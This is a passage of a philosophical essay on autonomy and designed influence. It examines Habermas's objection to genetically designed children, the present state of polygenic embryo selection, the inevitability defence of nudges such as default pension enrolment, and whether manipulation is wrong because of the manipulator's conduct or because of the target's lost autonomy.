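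The first part of the answer depends on measuring how far Ernie is actually subject to Diana. If we instead measure how hard it is to subject him to another's will, as Garnett does in *The Autonomous Life*, he may be no worse off than Bernie. Diana could have designed Bernie just as easily, and neither man has a trait that would protect him from her in future. The easiest way to keep the contrast between them is to say that a person can lose independence both by being easy to rule and by actually being ruled.

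Garnett's explanation works less well for Sally, the kind woman who woke up with a murderer's values. She was subject to the psychologists' will, so the explanation implies that she was less free but perhaps still to blame. Many people excuse her completely, and they may feel the same about Natalie, who was subject to nobody's will. Their reluctance to blame Natalie can't come from confusing responsibility with independence. The two-part answer is more convincing for Nora, whose values mostly survived. Her client can fairly resent her for walking out a week before the hearing, even if she is also right to say that the decision was partly the company's.

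## Would a genetically designed child be less autonomous than one shaped by chance?

In one of her histories, Nora wants the sea because she inherited a solitary temperament. Suppose instead her parents chose that temperament. They loved the coast, hoped their daughter would too, and paid a laboratory to edit a few genes in the embryo that became Nora. (No laboratory could do this, since temperament doesn't depend on a few genes.) She ends up with the same genome that chance gave her in the original story.

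Ernie, whose zygote the goddess Diana built, raises a similar puzzle. But unlike Diana, Nora's parents can't foresee what their child will do, and Nora can find out what they did. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks finding out could damage her autonomy.

### The author of a life

Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, a book first published in German in 2001, argues roughly as follows:

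1. To live autonomously and take part in morality as an equal, a person has to see herself as the author of her life, who speaks with her own voice and answers for what she does.
2. Other people have shaped her since birth. To tell who she is from what they have made of her, she needs something of her own that goes back further than her upbringing. Her body provides this, because it had a natural beginning that no other person controlled.
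3. If her parents chose her genes to suit their own preferences, their intention was already present at that beginning, and she can't answer it back as she can answer her upbringing.
4. She may therefore see herself as only the co-author of her life. She and her parents are also no longer equals, because they designed her and she could never have designed them.

The second step draws on Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, that people can start something new because each birth is itself a new beginning. The third depends on Habermas's view that parents bring up a child through reasons, even if she is too young to follow them. He thinks she can later question those reasons and free herself from their effects, and that analysis can resolve even neuroses. He calls a genetic program, by contrast, "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

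Habermas worries about the daughter who rejects her parents' intention in choosing her genes but must live with its result. He accepts that a daughter who welcomes the musical talent her parents picked for her has lost nothing. He also allows parents to prevent a terrible disease, because they can presume that the child would agree. His argument does not assume that genes determine what people do.

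### Powers, self-understanding and relations

Very little of this argument concerns the child's powers. Habermas grants that everyone, designed or not, has to live with a body she did not choose. The designer doesn't force the child to do anything or take away her rights. Even the third step doesn't show that design reduces her powers, because she couldn't revise a genome produced by chance either. Nora can't argue with a solitary temperament whether or not someone chose it, and in either case she can indulge it, fight it or find a use for it.

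The first two steps, and the worry about co-authorship, concern how Nora understands herself. Habermas says the change happens in her mind when she learns of the design, so it depends on what she believes. If her parents falsely told her that they had edited her embryo, she could feel just as alienated as if they had. If they had edited it and she never found out, she wouldn't feel alienated. Habermas replies that parents who hid the edit would be deceiving her about an important fact of her life. That deception would be a further wrong, but it doesn't show that the edit itself made her less autonomous.

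He isn't certain that the knowledge would trouble her anyway. People got used to what Copernicus and Darwin told them, and he asks why they shouldn't get used to this too and say "so what?"

The claim about equality concerns the designed child's relation to her parents, so it could be true even if her capacities were unharmed and she never thought about that relation.

### What does it matter who chose?

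Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy objected that a person's moral standing should not depend on whether her genes came from nature and her parents' choice of partner or from a designer's preferences. Habermas answers that a designed person has somebody to hold responsible. A woman with a gift for mathematics who would rather have been an athlete can demand to know why her parents chose mathematics.

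But he adds that once parents can choose their child's genes, every child can regard her genome as the result of something her parents did or failed to do. An undesigned daughter could ask why they left her genes to chance. So once the technology exists, both daughters can make this complaint.

Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, thinks that many critics have dismissed Habermas too quickly, but finds two problems with Habermas's appeal to an uncontrolled beginning. First, other people already influence a child before birth, for example through what her mother eats, and nobody thinks this stops her from being the author of her life. Second, Habermas makes an exception for disease, but if seeing oneself as an author requires a genome that nobody controlled, a child whose parents removed a disease gene should lack this self-understanding too. Habermas could say that curing a disease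 imposes no contestable values on her. Pugh replies that health is itself a value, and that people disagree about what it includes. Some deaf parents, for instance, don't regard deafness as an affliction.

Habermas would do better to rely on consent alone. Removing the disease gene would then be acceptable because the child would accept it, while choosing her temperament might not be. This is close to Garnett's condition that another person's will is foreign to someone only if she would reject it.

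Consent also explains why Habermas does not object to artificial genes as such. He says his argument no longer applies if a person chose the change herself or could painlessly undo it. Herissone-Kelly (2012) argues that the same reasoning should count against adults who enhance themselves. If that were right, design would be a problem even when people design themselves, and the involvement of another person would matter less to Habermas's argument than he thinks.

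### Upbringing can be irreversible too

Habermas considers a girl whose parents drill her in tennis when she is too young to accept or refuse. She may become a champion or grow up to resent years of useless training. He concedes that if the training is irreversible and aimed at a particular career, it is open to the same objection as genetic design. He therefore criticizes such training and still objects to genetic design.

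This is a fair answer to people who defend genetic enhancement by saying that parents have always shaped their children. But it also weakens his contrast between genes and upbringing. If what matters is whether the child can later revise what her parents did, an edited gene might in principle be easier to revise than early training. Pugh quotes Nick Bostrom, who expects our descendants to have the technology to thwart our designs. Pugh answers that a child would still have to wait until she was old enough to consent to a reversal, and might not dare to tell her parents she wanted one after they had spent so much money on her.

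Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, point out that schooling is also partly forced on young children without dialogue, and that Habermas doesn't object to it. They add that parents who decide against a genetic edit haven't consulted the child either.

### Traits that suit any life

A design could restrict a child by committing her to one kind of life, but it need not. Allen Buchanan and three colleagues argued in 2000 that some traits, such as a good memory, are general-purpose means, useful for carrying out nearly any plan of life. On this view, parents who improve their daughter's memory don't express an expectation about what she will do with it.

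Habermas replies that parents can't know that such a trait will benefit her. Being unable to forget can be a curse, high intelligence may attract envy, and even a mild handicap may be an advantage. Pugh answers that parents can't be certain that anything they do for a child will benefit the child. A bedtime story could in principle cause deep melancholy instead of a love of reading, but parents can still reasonably read one.

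Habermas's examples show that parents may be wrong about what is good for their daughter, but not that they have chosen her life for her. Someone with an excellent memory can still choose between very different lives, such as being a lawyer or a nun.

Schaefer and colleagues go further and argue that design could make a child more autonomous. Most accounts of autonomy give some role to reasoning, such as drawing correct inferences, understanding one's situation and examining one's own values critically. On those accounts, improving these abilities should improve autonomy. It should also help the child see through manipulation, including her parents' own attempts to push her toward the life they had in mind.

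In *Enhancement, Autonomy, and the Limits of Beneficence*, Chambers (2026) replies that this confuses respecting a person's autonomy with doing her good. Chambers argues that such edits may increase the child's well-being but can't make her more autonomous, and that they violate her autonomy because they take control of her body and mind without her consent.

Each side is right about a different sense of autonomy. If autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values, better reasoning seems able to increase it, whoever supplied it. But better reasoning can't make up for a violation if autonomy is a boundary that other people must not cross. In that case, it is unclear whose boundary the parents crossed, since, as Schaefer and colleagues say, an embryo is not yet an autonomous agent.

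### The best case for Habermas

Habermas's argument is most convincing about a designed child's relation to her parents. Suppose Nora is fifteen, knows about the edit and is tired of hearing about the sea. Pugh points out that such a child embodies what she wants to rebel against, so telling her that she is free to disobey may not help much. When she enjoys an evening alone, she is enjoying what her parents arranged for her to enjoy. If she goes to a party to spite them, she has to struggle against a temperament they gave her. If she had the same temperament by chance, she would face the same struggle, but not against another person.

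This is a real difference between design and chance. It concerns independence from others, and it exists even if the designed Nora reasons just as well and has just as many options. But Habermas overstates it when he says the two generations can no longer be equals. The parents acted once, before she was born, and the edit gives them no more power over her at fifteen than other parents have.

The loss of autonomy may also be small. If the edit raised Nora's chance of moving to the coast from 10 to 15 percent, her parents would have influenced the move much less than a company that spent two years trying to get her to go.

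### Choosing an embryo instead of changing one

In the case so far, the laboratory edited Nora's embryo, and she would still have existed without the edit. Clinics can also select embryos without editing them. They create several, test each one, and let the parents choose which to implant. If Nora's parents had picked her embryo because it seemed likely to grow into a solitary child, she could not complain that they had made her solitary, because choosing another embryo would have produced a different child rather than a more sociable Nora.

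Genetic selection raises the non-identity problem, because the selected child would not otherwise have existed. Schaefer and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to say that selection violates anyone's autonomy, since it would be odd to say that never creating a child respects her autonomy. Diana's design of Ernie resembles selection in this respect, because Ernie would never have existed without her.

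Habermas's main argument has the same limit. It requires a person who can think of herself as someone who might have existed without the intervention. When Ronald Dworkin challenged him with cases in which the design determines who will exist, Habermas replied that other people could still criticize the design, although the person herself could not. His objections to selection are mostly about the parents, who create embryos on the condition that one passes a test and judge unilaterally which lives are worth starting. He says he is unsure whether this is wrong when the aim is to spare a child severe suffering.

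One worry about autonomy does apply to embryo selection. Parents who paid for a promising embryo may expect the child to do well in return. Schaefer and colleagues discuss Dena Davis's version of this worry, which is that parents will be less tolerant of a child who departs from their plan. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel 2026) describes screening companies as pressuring parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. But this pressure affects the child through how her parents treat her after she is born, so she can argue with it, as Habermas says she can argue with the rest of her upbringing.

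### What parents can buy in 2026

Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus already sell embryo selection for complex traits, which Live Science (2026) calls polygenic embryo selection. Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, hair and eye colour, and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* adds attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and handedness to the list. None of these services comes close to letting parents choose a specific desire, such as a wish to live by the sea.

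The geneticist Ralph Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that companies score each embryo by adding up the tiny effects of genetic variants that large studies have linked to a trait, then rank the embryos. Parents ideally need at least five embryos. The scores explain about 10 percent of the variation in a trait on average, and they work less well for people without European ancestry because most of the studies used Europeans.

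A rough calculation shows what such a score could do for IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points:

- Among unrelated people, the predictions would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points (15 × √0.1).
- Among siblings, who have about half as much genetic variance, it would be about 3.4 points.
- The highest of ten embryos would on average be about 1.5 of these standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 5 points over choosing at random. With five embryos, the gain would be about 4 points.

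If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the chosen child would have only about a two in three chance of scoring higher than a sibling from one of the other embryos.

The companies promise larger gains. Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, the highest would be about 7 points above the average of the ten, and the score would have to explain nearly 20 percent of the variation in IQ. Astral Codex Ten puts the gain from Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 points and reports that Herasight has called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable.

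Professional bodies are sceptical of polygenic embryo screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that it is not ready for clinical use and that clinics should not offer it for now. The society's ethics committee says in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that nobody should use it to select nonmedical traits. The European fertility society ESHRE accepts that polygenic scores can identify groups at risk, but considers predictions for individuals highly unreliable.

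Editing an embryo to change such traits would be much harder. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, but he was trying to disable only one gene, to protect them from HIV. Height and intelligence depend on very many genes. By Porneso's figures, changing both copies of a height variant would add between 0.2 and 2 millimetres, so making someone 5 centimetres taller would take at least 25 successful changes and perhaps 250.

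Scientists also don't know which changes to make. Almost all the variants in these scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, and researchers have trouble showing that they cause anything. A clinic can rank embryos by a variant that only correlates with height, but editing that variant would not make anyone taller.

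## If some influence is unavoidable, is deliberate influence any worse?

A clinic that has created ten embryos has to implant one first, so parents who refuse to pick leave the choice to the embryologist or to luck. Many everyday decisions are similar. A cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the line, and a pension plan needs a default for people who never return the form. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudges, think this removes much of the objection to influencing people deliberately.

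### The cafeteria and the pension form

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers as well off as possible, to make them as obese as possible, or at random. She could also try to give them what they would choose on their own, but they may have no firm preference until they see the arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would advocate obesity or randomness. They conclude that she should aim at her customers' welfare, and that this coerces nobody, since anyone can still walk past the fruit and take a dessert.

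Sunstein and Thaler's main real example is the 401(k), an American workplace pension. In most plans at the time, new employees had to sign up. Madrian and Shea studied what happened when employees were enrolled unless they opted out, and found that initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent. The default contribution was 3 percent of pay. Most employees kept that rate, although fewer than 1 percent of those hired under the old system had chosen it. Sunstein and Thaler say that no law of nature makes zero the right contribution for someone who does nothing. Both enrolment rules influence employees, so Sunstein and Thaler see no more meddling in one than in the other.

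Later research found that such defaults affect savings less than these figures suggest. One reason is that many people sign up eventually. In data from *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a review from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 55 percent in their second month to 80 percent by the twentieth. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) also accounted for people changing jobs and often withdrawing their savings when they leave. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, they estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income.

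*Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports a similar pattern for defaults that raise contributions automatically over time. At firms that added this feature to automatic enrolment, the gain shrank from 1.8 percent of income to 0.3 percent once the researchers used people's actual behaviour. A default can therefore largely determine whether someone is in a plan this year but have little effect on what she has saved by retirement.

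### No new kind of influence

Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out the inevitability argument as follows:

1. All the influences that a nudge exerts on people's choices are of a kind that would have been present without it.
2. An intervention does not wrong people if all its influences are of a kind that would have been present anyway.
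3. So the nudge does not wrong them.

Any two influences differ in some way, so the argument needs a rule about which differences matter. Douglas suggests that a new influence differs in kind from the old one only if it is more morally problematic. But on this generous reading, nobody can accept step 1 without first deciding whether a deliberate influence is more problematic than an accidental one, so the argument can't show that it isn't.

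A nudge may also push in a different direction from the influence it replaces. Suppose a customer mildly prefers unhealthy food, and the old arrangement happened to favour that preference, while the new one works against it. A careless rearrangement could have done the same, so this difference can't be what makes deliberate influence worse.

Douglas's main objection uses the example of a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air to give customers a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Body chemistry influences everyone's appetite anyway, so the staff have only replaced one set of chemical influences with another. If the argument works for moving the salad, it seems to work for the spray too, yet most people would think the spray wrongs the customers. The philosopher Ivanković replies that several differences between nudges and such drugs, including how invasive they are and how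 easily people can avoid them, may together justify treating them differently, even if none is enough alone.

That may well justify the influence in the salad case, but it relies on considerations besides inevitability. Almost any way of changing a desire can also occur by accident. If that were enough to excuse deliberate influence, the company would have been justified in giving Nora a fever to make her love the sea, since fevers sometimes change people's tastes anyway.

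### A push on the subway

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with an analogy. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, making the rival late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse Jones for bumping his rival on purpose.

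The analogy shows that an influence isn't legitimate just because some influence of the same sort was bound to occur. It does not show that the cafeteria director acts wrongly, because she may have a justification that Jones lacks. The analogy may also make deliberate influence look worse than it is, because ordinary jostling would probably have left the rival on the train, whereas a random arrangement of food could influence customers as much as a planned one. In a closer comparison, the crowd is certain to push one passenger out at the next stop, and Jones makes sure that it is his rival. Jones still behaves badly, but his rival is no later than if the crowd had pushed him out by chance.

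The analogy also leaves open whether people lose autonomy when someone influences them deliberately. Jones's rival has lost an opportunity and has a complaint against Jones, but he wants the job as much as before and reasons just as well. One could accept the analogy and still think that a deliberate nudge wrongs people without reducing their autonomy more than an accidental one would.

### What Hausman and Welch concede

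In a 2010 paper that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch define autonomy as the extent to which people have control over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives her staff a new option, but if she sets a default, she pushes them toward one option by means other than rational persuasion. Their choice then reflects her tactics as well as their own evaluation of the alternatives, so Hausman and Welch think the staff have less autonomy.

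Hausman and Welch concede much of the inevitability argument. Where people can't avoid shaping others' choices, doing so must be permissible. If the same weaknesses would have affected someone's choice anyway, her action is arguably no less her own. They are more worried about influences that distort choices further, such as a government flashing "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice, if that worked. But they insist that even when an accidental influence would have been just as strong, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another."

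This last claim is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Hausman and Welch's definition of autonomy. If an accidental arrangement would have affected a diner's evaluations just as strongly, she has as much control over them when someone arranges the food on purpose, but less independence from others. Hausman and Welch therefore have two objections to nudges, one about control and one about independence, and only the second still applies where influence is unavoidable.

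Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, adds that calculated influence is avoidable even if influence in general is not. He compares two employers. One trains her employees to evaluate the pension options and then requires them to choose. The other sets the default so that her employees will save what she considers prudent. Both mean well, but only the second is trying to control what her employees choose. In Hausman's view, if she congratulates herself because they all picked the plans she thought best, she is celebrating her power over them.

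Hausman nevertheless suspects that nudges are too weak to be a serious threat to autonomy. He cites a trial in which reminders, financial incentives and social support all failed to get patients to take their medicine more reliably. We can learn little from this trial about defaults, which had a large effect on enrolment in Madrian and Shea's study. The small long-run effect on savings is better evidence for his view.

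A nudge may also impose less if people accept its aim. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans by Hagman and colleagues. About 76 percent of the Americans accepted a company cafeteria that put healthy food at eye level to improve employees' diets. Fewer than half accepted making people organ donors unless they opted out, or adding a climate fee to air fares unless travellers declined it. If people would answer similarly about their own choices, then by Garnett's test the cafeteria would subject few Americans to a foreign will, and the donation default many more.

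### Who controls the power to nudge?

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, connects Hausman and Welch's remark about imposing one's will to Pettit's idea of domination. He says that an agent has *alien control* over a person if it has a power to influence her life that she does not control. The economist and philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that merely authorizing a government to nudge gives it arbitrary power over its citizens. On this view, the objection holds even if people can still opt out or the nudge gives them what they want.

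Schmidt answers that power is not alien if the people subject to it control it. For example, someone who wants to eat less sugar might give her partner the key to her candy cabinet. She controls his power to limit what she eats, because she set the terms and can get the key back with a day's notice.

Schmidt sets two conditions for governments that use nudges. The nudges must be transparent enough that a watchful person could recognize each one and understand its purpose with reasonable effort. Announcing that the government uses subliminal messages would not meet this condition, because viewers still couldn't spot the messages. Citizens must also share control of the nudges equally, which requires, in addition to elections, courts and regulators that check the government and groups that can challenge a policy before and after it takes effect.

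The pension default can plausibly meet both conditions. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* explains that the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically. Anyone can read the law and campaign against it. By contrast, Nora had no say in the property company's campaign and no way to find out about it. Schmidt thinks companies' nudges are typically like this, and that public nudges can therefore reduce alien control overall. For example, a government could require websites to make strict privacy settings the default, or put traffic-light labels on food whose packaging makes it look healthier than it is.

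Public control less clearly resolves the complaint of a citizen who voted against the default. Schmidt says that her control can be indirect, through representatives and campaign groups, and that it need not be active. He compares it to riding a horse that is already going the right way. The rider is in control because she would pull the reins if it strayed. But a single citizen can't redirect a government the way a rider can turn her horse. Democratic control may stop officials from imposing their will on the public, but an outvoted citizen still has a default that other people chose for her. She can opt out of the pension, though, which she could not do with a tax.

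### Accident, lottery and purpose

Suppose Nora's law firm hires a hundred people a year, and they respond to defaults as the employees in Madrian and Shea's study did. If nobody does the opposite of what the default suggests, 49 of them join the pension plan whatever the form says, and 14 stay out whatever it says. The other 37 end up wherever the default puts them. The firm could set the default in three ways:

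| Policy | What decides the result for the 37 | Does it depend on what the firm wants for them? | Can the firm still steer them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: keep an old form that nobody thought about | Whatever the old form says | No | Yes, by changing the form |
| Lottery: draw the default by lot | The draw | No | Not if the draw binds it |
| Purpose: choose a default to get people to save | The firm's decision | Yes | Yes |

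If the resulting forms are identical, the 37 have the same control over their pensions under all three policies, with the same options, the same inertia and the same way to opt out. But their pensions depend on what someone else wants for them only under the last policy. Nora's love of the sea depended on her mother's wishes in the same way when her mother schemed to produce it.

If too many people opted out, a firm trying to steer its employees could later make the opt-out form longer and harder to find, which would reduce their control. An old form or a completed draw would not change in response to employees' choices. The republican worry divides the policies differently. Under Schmidt's definition, a firm that knows about the effect and leaves the old form alone still has the power to steer its staff, even if it never uses it, while a binding lottery removes that power.

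Deliberate influence can also serve the people it influences. Suppose 30 of the 37 would want to save if they thought about it, and 7 would not. A form that enrols them in the plan gives 30 of them what they would want, and a form that leaves them out gives 7 what they would want. Choosing between the forms by a fair draw would suit 18.5 on average. If autonomy includes living by one's own values, a firm that tries to match its employees' values supports their autonomy better than a random draw does. But a firm that wanted to save money on pension contributions would choose the form that suits only 7.

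Sunstein and Thaler ask whether anyone would advocate arranging options at random. For ballot papers, many people would, because the officials who would otherwise choose the order may care who wins. Random ordering protects people from a bad designer, but it also prevents a good designer from helping them.

Sunstein and Thaler would question whether the 37 have any existing view for the firm to match. They argue that when the arrangement of options strongly affects what people choose, those people have no true preferences. If so, the default can't override their preferences, but it matters more who sets it, because an employee without a settled view about saving may end up with the firm's view, while one who has a settled view can fill in the form accordingly.

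The firm could also have no default and require everyone to tick a box. Sunstein and Thaler report research finding that more people enrolled under such plans than when they had to sign up, but fewer than under automatic enrolment. They object that some people would rather not choose, and that forcing them to is paternalistic too. That is a fair reason to think twice about the policy, but in giving it they concede that the firm could avoid setting a default. Even without a default, the form has to list one of the boxes first.

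### Refusing to choose

Once the cafeteria director knows that the position of food affects what people eat, she can't avoid responsibility by leaving it where it is, because she could move it and knows roughly what will happen if she doesn't. Sunstein is right that she can't avoid the effect altogether, and that defaults that arose from custom also influence people.

But foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it. Suppose she keeps the desserts at the front because they are quickest to restock there. She expects customers to eat more cake, but she would keep the desserts there even if customers ate less cake as a result. Her choice affects their health, and they can criticize her for it, but she isn't imposing her will on their diet, because what they eat does not depend on what she wants them to eat.

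Leaving things alone can also steer people. Suppose Nora's firm discovers that its old form keeps 37 people a year out of the pension plan, and it keeps the form because this saves it the matching contributions. If the form had the opposite effect, the firm would replace it. The influence is now designed, although the form hasn't changed. The employees have as much control over their savings as before, but what suits the firm now partly determines whether they save.

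## Is manipulation wrong because of the manipulator or because of the victim's lost autonomy?

Suppose one firm keeps an old form to save money on its employees' pensions, and another keeps the same form because it never thought about it. Employees at both firms have the same control over their savings, but those at the first have more reason to be angry. Much of what seems bad about designed influence may likewise be the designer's conduct rather than any loss to the person influenced. The company's campaign would then be worse than a fever only because of how the company behaved, and people who say that manipulation undermines autonomy would be mistaking the manipulator's wrongdoing for damage to the victim's autonomy.

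### A failed campaign and a bad dream

Suppose the company plants its articles and sends its man to the sailing club, but Nora doesn't read magazines, finds him dull and never thinks about the coast. She would still have a complaint against the company if she found out, although she has lost no autonomy.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) distinguishes manipulation as a process, or manipulative conduct, from its result, manipulated behaviour. The company's conduct was manipulative, but it produced no manipulated behaviour.

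Klenk also describes an accident that has the same effect as a successful manipulation. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Klenk imagines instead that Iago is honest and that Othello gets the same false belief from a bad dream or the onset of insanity. The killing is just as terrible, but nobody has manipulated or wronged Othello.

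The two tests refute only the simple view that manipulation is wrong when, and only when, the victim loses autonomy. They leave open whether the wrong is connected with autonomy in some other way, because they give the same results for murder. A poisoner wrongs his intended victim even if the victim never touches the glass and so isn't harmed, and a man killed by lightning hasn't been wronged. Yet nobody infers that the wrongness of murder is unconnected with death. Trying to kill someone is wrong largely because of what success would do to him, and trying to manipulate Nora might likewise be wrong because of what success would do to her autonomy.

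In the debate about responsibility, De Marco and Cyr call natural-force cases the typical problem for views that focus on the manipulator, because the storm seems to excuse Natalie as much as the psychologists' manipulation excuses Sally. But these cases are no problem for the claim that the psychologists *wronged* Sally, since a storm can't wrong anyone.

Klenk defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains in the right way. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago got him to hold it. This definition distinguishes Iago's lies from the dream, but it does so by referring to how Iago treated Othello, so it can't show that Othello governs himself any worse after the lies than after the dream.

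### Buss on choice and romance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss gave two reasons in 2005 for separating the duty not to manipulate people from the value of autonomy. First, a manipulator usually relies on his target to make her own choice, and Buss thinks someone who still makes her own choices has not lost her autonomy. Second, Buss denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, because manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often harmless or even valuable.

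Her main example is romantic love. Suppose a man on a first date hides his nerves and has chosen the restaurant for its flattering light. He is manipulating his date a little, but she might be disappointed if he stopped.

Buss is right that the company needed Nora to choose, since only she could hand in her notice. But Ernie and Sally make choices too. On most accounts, a choice is autonomous only if the desires and values behind it are the person's own.

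The Encyclopedia also suggests the reply that false beliefs may leave a person's values and reasoning intact but make her less able to achieve her chosen ends, which is plausibly a loss of some kind of autonomy. This seems right, but false beliefs acquired by accident have the same effect. One of Garnett's two investors relied on a firm's false figures and the other on an out-of-date brochure, and both were less able to achieve their ends. If this is how manipulation reduces autonomy, the fraud reduced the first investor's autonomy no more than the brochure reduced the second's.

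The argument about romance shows that an autonomous person can welcome some manipulation without welcoming all of it. The woman on the date may enjoy the man's charm and still object if he has paid her best friend to praise him. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler agree with Buss that seduction, and hence deception, is sometimes fine, but they think autonomy helps explain why deception is wrong in other cases. Buss's examples are a good reason not to condemn all manipulation on grounds of autonomy, though they don't show that autonomy is irrelevant when the target would object.

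### Keeping Tonya to her decision

When Irving manipulates Tonya into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner, it is harder to explain the wrong as a loss of autonomy. Many people think he should have found another way. If they are right, what he did was *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there was a reason against it, even if other reasons outweighed it.

A defender of the autonomy explanation could deny this and say that nothing counts against what Irving did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more plausible defence, that he briefly undermined Tonya's autonomy to protect it in the long run.

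Whether Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy depends on the details. Suppose Tonya is about to phone her old partner, and Irving makes her feel guilty by reminding her how many nights her sister sat up with her. She puts the phone down. Guilt moved her for those few minutes, but without it longing would have moved her, and it isn't obvious that guilt left her with less control. Now suppose a card from her sister had fallen out of a book instead and made her feel just as guilty. Few people would say that the card undermined her autonomy, even briefly.

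If the same guilt does no damage to Tonya's autonomy when it comes from a card, Irving's guilt trip is probably wrong because of something about what he did. It would also seem regrettable if it failed and Tonya made the call. We could explain why a failed poisoning is wrong by pointing to the harm it would have done if it had succeeded, but that explanation doesn't work here, because a successful guilt trip would not have left Tonya with less control over her life.

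Tonya's own attitude matters. If she had told Irving a week earlier to stop her by any means he could, there would be little to regret. Irving's fault therefore seems to be that he imposed something on her, which could be described as a lack of respect or, in Garnett's terms, as subjecting her to a foreign will.

### Levers and negligence

Several philosophers trace the wrong of manipulation to the manipulator's attitude. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". He knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones because a bad reason may work better.

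In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk requires less than this. He thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence. A manipulator chooses a method because it will get someone to believe, feel or do something, not because it will reveal reasons to them. For example, a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students will notice it wants them to eat it and doesn't much care how they come to do so. He need not want them to choose it for bad reasons. In his paper on technology, Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

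Marcia Baron's account is broader. In 2003 she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess in Aristotle's sense. Manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, whether in their methods, their targets or their aims. People with the opposite vice try too little to influence others, and so keep useful advice to themselves or let a drunk friend drive home. Baron's account explains why a guilt trip and a trick seem to be related faults, although one works by pressure and the other by deceit. But someone who keeps giving you sound arguments after you have asked her to stop also goes too far, and the Encyclopedia points out that she doesn't seem to be manipulating you.

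All three accounts handle both tests easily. The company has the same attitude toward Nora whether or not its campaign works, and a dream has no attitude toward anyone. The accounts also explain what is wrong with Irving's guilt trip if he mentioned the sister only because he thought it would work.

However, it is hard to explain why these attitudes are faults without mentioning the target's autonomy. Negligence is a failure to take care of something. A driver who doesn't check her mirrors is negligent because there are other people on the road. Similarly, the company owes it to Nora to take care to reveal reasons to her because she can assess them and run her life by them.

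Autonomy therefore still has a role in Mills's and Klenk's explanations. On their accounts, a manipulator can wrong Nora by failing to respect her capacity to govern herself, even without damaging that capacity. Similarly, a nurse who leaves patients' files on a bus fails to respect their privacy even if nobody opens the files.

### The gift-giver

Kate Manne uses the example of Joan to ask whether a manipulator has to know what she is doing. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

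Baron also thinks manipulators can be unaware of their aims. In her view, it is enough that manipulators aim to get another person to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that small children can be manipulative before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

Joan may be manipulating her relatives, because an influence can depend on an aim that the person exerting it has not admitted to herself. Another aunt might give equally lavish presents because she loves shopping, and her relatives might also feel guilty. But if Joan's presents get bigger when a nephew forgets her birthday, and she would lose interest in giving them if they stopped making him feel bad, then her generosity depends on its effect on him in a way that the other aunt's does not.

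If designed influence had to be consciously planned, Joan's presents would be an impersonal cause of her nephew's guilt, like a fever or a gene. This seems wrong, even though she deserves less blame than a schemer. How much an influence depends on someone's aim is separate from how badly that person has behaved. A theory on which designed influence is bad only because of the manipulator's guilty mind will explain little about Joan's case.

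### Using someone's own judgment

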